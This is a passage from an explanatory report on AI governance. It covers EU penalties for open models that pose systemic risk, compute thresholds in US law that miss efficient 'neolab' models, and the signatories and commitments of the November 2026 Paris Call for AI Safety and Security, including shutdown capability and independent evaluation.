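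Developers of free, open models are normally exempt from some of the EU's paperwork, but not if the model poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with no revenue, the maximum is €15 million, or about 0.2% of what Safe Superintelligence has raised.

The compute thresholds are also starting to miss capable models. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the American threshold, so a neolab that learned to train as efficiently could build a model close to the frontier and have no obligations under California's SB 53. A test based on spending or on a model's measured abilities would cover more of these companies. New York's legislature had already written a spending test.

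### The Paris Call

Companies can also accept duties voluntarily. On 9 November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at which ten AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Sakana AI. A copy the Dutch government published a day later omits Sakana AI and adds three governments.

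None of the companies in the table of stated aims, including Safe Superintelligence, signed the text. Of the signatories, Sakana AI has the best claim to be a neolab. Two former Google researchers, David Ha and Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, founded it in Tokyo in 2023 to look for alternatives to ever larger models. Leonis would also count Mistral as one. The absent companies did not necessarily refuse, since nobody has published a list of those invited and the text is still open for signature.

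Signing the Paris declaration would commit a neolab to more than American law requires. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That would cover a lab that has released nothing. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

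One new laboratory focused mainly on safety, LawZero, did support the declaration, as a civil society group. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded it in 2025 as a non-profit to develop AI that is safe by design. It started with about $30 million from donors, less than half a per cent of what investors have put into Safe Superintelligence.
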